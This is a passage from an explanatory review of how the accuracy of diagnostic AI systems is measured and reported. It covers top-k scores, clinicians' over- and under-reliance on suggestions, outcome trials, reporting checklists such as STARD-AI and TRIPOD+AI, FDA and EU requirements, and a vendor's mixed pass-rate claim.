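A possible benefit appears in the physicians' top-three lists, which included the right diagnosis in 49.2% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 39.2% without it. This difference could also be due to chance (P = 0.291), but if it is real, it fits the calculation at the start of this section.

| | Right diagnosis in the first three | Right diagnosis first | First, as a share of those listed |
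|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with Prof. Valmed | 49.2% | 33.3% | 68% |
| Physicians without it | 39.2% | 35.0% | 89% |
| Prof. Valmed alone | 47.6% | 33.3% | 70% |

Physicians with the Prof. Valmed software listed the right diagnosis more often than the control group, but when they listed it, they were less likely to put it first. If they had ranked it first as reliably as the control group did, their top-one accuracy would have been about 44%. The software alone showed a very similar pattern, as would be expected if many physicians adopted its list without reordering it. Reporting only top-three accuracy would have made the software look more helpful than it was.

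### How a wrong suggestion misleads a doctor

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. To see how they affect accuracy, suppose a doctor and a diagnostic system assess the same 100 patients. Both are correct on 50 patients, only the doctor on 10, only the system on 20, and neither on 20. The doctor alone is right 60% of the time and the system 70%. After seeing the system's answer, the doctor can switch to it or keep the original diagnosis.

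| Doctor's behaviour | Switches when only the system is right | Switches when only the doctor is right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Switches half the time | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Usually recognises a wrong suggestion | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Is more easily persuaded by wrong suggestions | 40% | 80% | 60% |

A doctor who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones will never do better than the system alone, however often they switch to its answer. The doctor and the system together do better than either alone only if the doctor accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. In the last row, eight patients gain a correct diagnosis and eight others lose one, so overall accuracy doesn't change and a trial would find no effect.

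Researchers can measure the two rates separately by recording each doctor's diagnosis before and after the suggestion. In ALLIANCE, exploratory analyses pointed to substantial over-reliance on Prof. Valmed, while under-reliance was uncommon. Bean and colleagues cite two studies with the opposite result. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in the other, physicians diagnosed only marginally better with a language model. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it, so the doctors must have rejected many correct suggestions.

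A wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor in several ways, most simply by arriving before the doctor has considered the alternatives. Take the patient with a scaly patch whose list has eczema first and tinea second. Without the list, the doctor might have scraped the skin to check for fungus. After reading "eczema" first, with a fluent explanation of why it fits, the doctor may instead look for signs of eczema, find some dry and itchy skin, and stop there. Psychologists call this anchoring. It is hard to correct because the doctor never orders the test that would have exposed the mistake.

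A doctor will notice if a system suggests a broken leg for a rash, but a good system's errors are mostly diseases that resemble the right one. A more accurate system may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to catch. Its users will also have less practice at catching them, because the system is usually right.

A list can also affect a decision by changing the physician's confidence. Before using Prof. Valmed, the physicians in ALLIANCE gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 39%, and 22% of the diagnoses were correct. Afterwards their confidence was 57% and their accuracy 33%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 percentage points to 24. The control group showed the same pattern, so part of the effect comes from looking things up, with or without the software. People feel surer when they find a source that agrees with them, whether or not the source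 is right. But physicians with the software reached that confidence in less than half the time, so they had less opportunity to find evidence against their diagnoses.

Having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's is a common proposal, but it isn't a sufficient safeguard against over-reliance. The physicians in ALLIANCE did this, and the researchers still found over-reliance. About two thirds of the users called Prof. Valmed trustworthy, but only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it. Showing the evidence for and against each diagnosis on the list might help more, as might naming the test that would distinguish the first diagnosis from the second. Developers would have to test such features with doctors, because adding them wouldn't change top-five accuracy.

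### Measuring what happens to patients

A doctor can accept the right diagnosis and still choose the wrong treatment, or choose the right treatment for the wrong reason. A trial can avoid both problems by measuring patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, describe such a trial in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. They randomly assigned clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to use the electronic medical record with or without help from a language model. The trial covered 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

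This outcome doesn't require anyone to establish the correct diagnosis, so it avoids most of the problems with reference standards. It also reflects whether the officer asked the right questions, noticed the suggestion, accepted it when it was right and prescribed the right drug, none of which a top-five score measures.

The disadvantage is that such a trial must be large. Suppose treatment fails for 5% of patients and a good system would reduce that to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group, or 13,400 in all. They would need more if they randomised clinicians instead of patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. ALLIANCE, by comparison, used 82 physicians and three written cases.

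A trial that follows patients also can't show which step failed. If a system made no difference, its list might have been poor, clinicians might have ignored a good list, or the clinic might have run out of the right drug. Researchers can find out by recording, for each patient, the system's list, the clinician's diagnosis before and after seeing it, and the treatment. With those records they can calculate L and c for the clinic's patients and see whether the developers should improve the model or the way it presents its answers.

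## What a report of diagnostic accuracy should state

Readers can check a top-five accuracy of 90% for leakage, selected patients or doubtful labels only if the researchers describe how they got the figure. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what that description should contain. They don't set a minimum accuracy or tell researchers how to run a study. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) say in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A paper can therefore meet every item and still describe a poor test, but its readers will be able to see that the test was poor.

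### STARD-AI

STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is the general guideline for studies of diagnostic tests. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the 2021 plan for an AI version, notes that researchers had already published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance. The finished version, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues), appeared on 15 September 2025.

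The STARD-AI guideline has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four are revised. The table follows *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, in which another research team paraphrased all the items for its own study, so the wording is not the guideline's. The last column gives the reason each topic matters for a top-k score.

| Topic | What the authors should state | Effect on a top-k score |
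|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Whether the data came from routine care, a new collection or an open repository, and whether the series was consecutive, random or chosen for convenience | Public cases may be in a language model's training data |
| Flow of cases | Exclusions in the order applied, for patients and for data, with a diagram | Leaving out unclear cases usually raises the score |
| Reference standard | The procedure, the reason for choosing it, who labelled the data, and whether the assessors knew the network's answers | Assessors who know the answers may agree with them too often |
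| Split | How many cases went to training, tuning, testing and external evaluation, and how the external cases differ | Overlap between the sets raises the score |
| Precision | The planned sample size and the reason for it, and confidence intervals for accuracy | A small test can give a high score by luck |
| Subgroups | Which analyses of variation were planned in advance, and an analysis of errors and fairness | An average can hide failures in one group |
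| Case mix | How severe the cases were, and whether conditions were as common as in the intended patients | The same network scores differently on a different mix |

STARD-AI suits a test for one condition better than a ranked list. For example, authors following it should state the cut-off for a positive result and whether they chose it in advance. In a top-k score, the equivalent of the cut-off is k. Authors should say when they chose k, because a team that computes every score from top-one to top-ten and puts the most flattering one in the abstract has chosen k after seeing the results.

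The guideline also includes a cross-tabulation of the test's results against the reference standard. For a yes-or-no test, that is a table with four numbers. For a ranked list, the closest equivalent is a row for each condition and a column for each rank. The ten invented skin patients used earlier to explain top-k accuracy would give:

| Correct diagnosis | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Not in first five |
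|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Psoriasis | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The most useful addition to a top-k score is probably a table with one row per condition, giving the number of held-out cases and how many had the correct diagnosis ranked first, second, third, fourth and fifth. Readers can use it to calculate top-k accuracy for every k up to five, top-k sensitivity averaged across conditions, a Wilson interval for each condition (if each patient supplied one case) and a score reweighted for their own clinic. A network that covers 400 conditions needs 400 rows, which fit easily in a supplementary file.

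Many studies publish too little for readers to reconstruct even a simple table of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* reports that its reviewers tried to reconstruct this table for studies that had omitted it, and often couldn't.

None of the paraphrased items specifically covers ties, the number of answers each participant could give, or the method of matching a written answer to the label. Authors who report top-k accuracy need to add all three, because each can change a score by several points.

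*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists other weaknesses of STARD-AI, including its length and its lack of detailed instructions for authors. Some researchers use the checklist anyway. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) includes a table that gives the page where the paper covers each item and rates the item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not applicable. The researchers rated their own paper, but readers can easily check the ratings using the page numbers.

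### TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM and DECIDE-AI

TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items and covers prediction models, which estimate the probability of a present or future condition. A network that gives each condition a probability is both a prediction model and a diagnostic test, so both STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI can apply. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, but TRIPOD+AI if the model works from features extracted from images or video. That distinction is hard to apply to a network that reads photographs and gives a ranked list. A sensible approach is to follow STARD-AI and add whatever TRIPOD+AI covers in more detail.

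Several of those additions apply to ranked lists. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should explain which measures they used, such as calibration or clinical utility, and why. If the diagnosis depends on judgement, they should give the assessors' qualifications. They should also compare the patients in the test with those in the development data, and give confidence intervals for important subgroups as well as for the whole test. TRIPOD+AI defines test data as sharing no participants with the training data, so a random split by image does not qualify if patients have several images each.

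They avoid the word "validation" for testing because it has two meanings, and write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A model can do well when tested on one group of patients and poorly when tested on another.

A report on a language model needs further items because the model can produce different answers to the same question and its training text may include the test cases (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*). TRIPOD-LLM, a version of the guideline for language models, came out in July 2024 and has 19 items, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Suh and colleagues combined it with a shorter checklist into a list of essentials, such as the exact model version, the date of use, the full prompt and the number of attempts per case.

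The number of attempts per case can matter as much as k. If a model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and researchers count a case as correct when the first answer is right in any of three independent attempts, the score rises to 94% (1 − 0.4³). The real gain would be smaller because repeated answers from one model tend to be similar, but the score would still not be top-one accuracy.

DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when clinicians first use a system with patients on a small scale. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 AI-specific items and ten generic ones. Authors describe the intended patients and users, how the system fits into the care pathway and what effect on patients they expect. They can also summarise safety results and human factors, meaning how people work with the system. Unlike a test on stored cases, such a study can measure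 how often clinicians pick the right diagnosis when it is on the list.

### Whether studies comply

Most studies do not report what they should. Suh and colleagues checked 246 radiology studies of language models, published between the end of November 2022 and the end of 2024. The table compares the studies published before TRIPOD-LLM with those published after it.

| What the study reported | All 246 | Before | After |
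|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of use | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Examples of prompts only | 32.9% | 25.8% | 40.2% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |

Nearly three quarters of the studies tested a model that nobody could identify exactly. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, released over more than a year, whose answers can differ. Of the 47 studies that compared a model with human readers, only 20 stated whether the readers were blinded to the data.

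The drop in full prompts isn't evidence that the guideline failed, because the later group covers only about five months and most of its papers were probably finished before their authors could have read the guideline. A fair test would need papers from 2026.

Audits of other fields have the same problem with timing. *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities* found that studies met a median of 53% of the TRIPOD+AI items, but all of those studies were submitted before the checklist came out. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reviewed 91 studies and found none that fully met TRIPOD+AI or CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging. Meeting every one of dozens of items is a very strict standard, so that result is less worrying than the specific gaps in reporting. The studies usually explained how they divided their data,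 but they were inconsistent in reporting calibration and image processing. None of these audits used STARD-AI, so it is too early to tell whether it has helped.

### What regulators ask for

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic network must satisfy a regulator. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is the fullest US statement on the evidence for such devices. Companies should tell the agency which clinical sites supplied the data, when, and how experts established the correct diagnoses. FDA reviewers also want to know whether the test cases are independent of the training data, for example because they come from different sites, and whether the developers were denied access to the test cases.

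The draft says that all performance estimates should have confidence intervals. Companies should also report performance for important subgroups, generally defined by patient characteristics (such as sex, age, race and disease severity), by site and by the equipment that collected the data. The label should mention known limitations, such as a rare form of a disease that only a few training patients had. The FDA's examples of suitable measures, including sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, are all for yes-or-no results, so a company whose network produces a ranked list would have to adapt them, most simply by reporting each condition separately.

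The draft is not binding. It says "should" about confidence intervals, although André and colleagues write that the FDA "requires" them, and each page is marked "Not for Implementation". It was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finalising it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October. A company that left out confidence intervals would not break a rule in this document, but reviewers would probably ask about them.

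FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers planned updates to AI devices after they go on sale. An accuracy score applies only to the version tested, so a company that updates its model needs to say which version that was.

Rules for language models are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for advice on how to assess them before and after sale. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments and that their advice varied widely. The agency also plans to draft guidance on the subject, according to Taylor.

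The main European Union law, the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), is binding but more general. It has applied since May 2021 and defines clinical evidence as clinical data and evaluation results sufficient in quality and amount for a qualified judgement on whether a device is safe and achieves its intended benefit. Under Article 61, the manufacturer must specify and justify the level of evidence the device needs. Software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess it before sale.

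The EU guidance MDCG 2020-1 divides the evidence for medical software into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the software's output has a sound medical link to the condition, that the software processes its input correctly and reliably, and that the output is useful for the intended patients in the intended setting. A top-five score on held-out cases is mainly evidence for the second part. It supports the third only if the cases resemble those of the intended patients.

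Neither the FDA's draft nor the EU regulation sets a minimum accuracy. That seems right, since an acceptable score for a list of rashes would be far too low for a list that includes heart attacks. Regulatory approval is therefore no substitute for reading the test results.

### A pass rate with two cut-offs

Companies also publish accuracy claims on their websites, where no checklist applies. Infermedica sells software that suggests possible conditions from a person's symptoms. Its web page *Acceptance Test Cases* gives a pass rate from tests on thousands of clinical cases and shows a selection of them. A case passes if the software ranks the expected condition in the top three or the top five, "depending on the complexity of the case." The page dates the last test to 12 January 2021, so the result is almost six years old and shows little about the current product.

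The rule has a reasonable motive. If someone has typical symptoms of athlete's foot, the software should rank it near the top. Back pain caused by adenomyosis, a disorder of the womb, resembles many other problems, and a good doctor might also list several of them first. A cut-off of five would be too lenient for the athlete's foot, and a cut-off of three might be too strict for the adenomyosis. The rule also suits an acceptance test, which software companies run to check that a new version hasn't broken anything. Each case in such a test needs a sensible standard, but the standards don't have to be the same.

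The pass rate is harder to interpret as a measure of accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases with these invented results:

| | Cases | Condition in first three | Condition in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 800 | 680 | 720 |
| Complex | 200 | 120 | 150 |

Top-three accuracy is 80% and top-five accuracy is 87%. Under the mixed rule, 680 simple cases and 150 complex ones pass, a rate of 83%. The pass rate must lie between the other two scores, because every case with the condition in the first three places passes and no case with it outside the first five does. The rate also depends on how many cases count as complex. Reclassifying the 40 simple cases with the condition in fourth or fifth place as complex would raise it to 87% without any change in the software.

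A reader would therefore need to know who judged each case's complexity, and whether they did so before the test. The number of cases in each group would also help, but the simplest solution is to publish top-one, top-three and top-five accuracy for all the cases.

The reader would also need to know whether the cases were held out. Infermedica says it regularly tests the software on them. If its developers correct the software whenever a case fails, which is what an acceptance test is for, they are tuning it to the test cases, and the pass rate is probably higher than it would be on new cases.

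It also matters who entered the symptoms. Many of the cases come from textbooks and published case reports, and some of the inputs nearly name the diagnosis. The input for a patient with scarlet fever includes "scarlet fever rash" and "strawberry tongue". The input for a patient with chronic urticaria (long-lasting hives) includes urticaria lasting more than six weeks, which is the usual definition. A doctor could supply such findings, but most people using a symptom checker at home would not describe their illness that way. The pass rate may be a fair measure of how well the software handles symptoms coded by experts, but may overstate how well it works for people who enter their own.

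### Matching the evidence to the claim

Infermedica's page supports a claim about the cases the company tested. A company that also wants to claim that its software is accurate for patients at an ordinary clinic, or that it improves their health, needs a different kind of study for each claim. Testing more cases of the same kind can't replace those studies.

Even a randomised trial needs a full report. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that only 36.5% of trial reports analysed the system's errors, and only 33.8% fully described how people and the AI worked together. Without those details, readers can't tell which step failed when a trial finds no benefit.

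Each of the first three claims in the table requires its own evidence and the evidence for any earlier claim. The fourth can be tested in a trial without the earlier tests, but their results help in deciding whether the system is safe enough to try.

| Claim | Study it needs | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| The network is right on these cases | A test on held-out cases, with no patient in both the training and test sets | The reference standard, the split, the rules for matching answers and breaking ties, and the rank counts for each condition |
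| It is right on patients like these | A test on consecutive or randomly chosen patients from the clinic or service in question | Every exclusion, the case mix, confidence intervals that allow for several images per patient, and results for each condition and subgroup |
| It is right at new hospitals | A test of the unchanged network at several hospitals that supplied no training data | Results for each hospital, with its case mix and equipment, and any recalibration |
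| It improves care | A randomised comparison of care with and without the system, usually after a small early study in clinical use | Patients' outcomes, harms, the system's errors, and how often clinicians accepted right and wrong suggestions |
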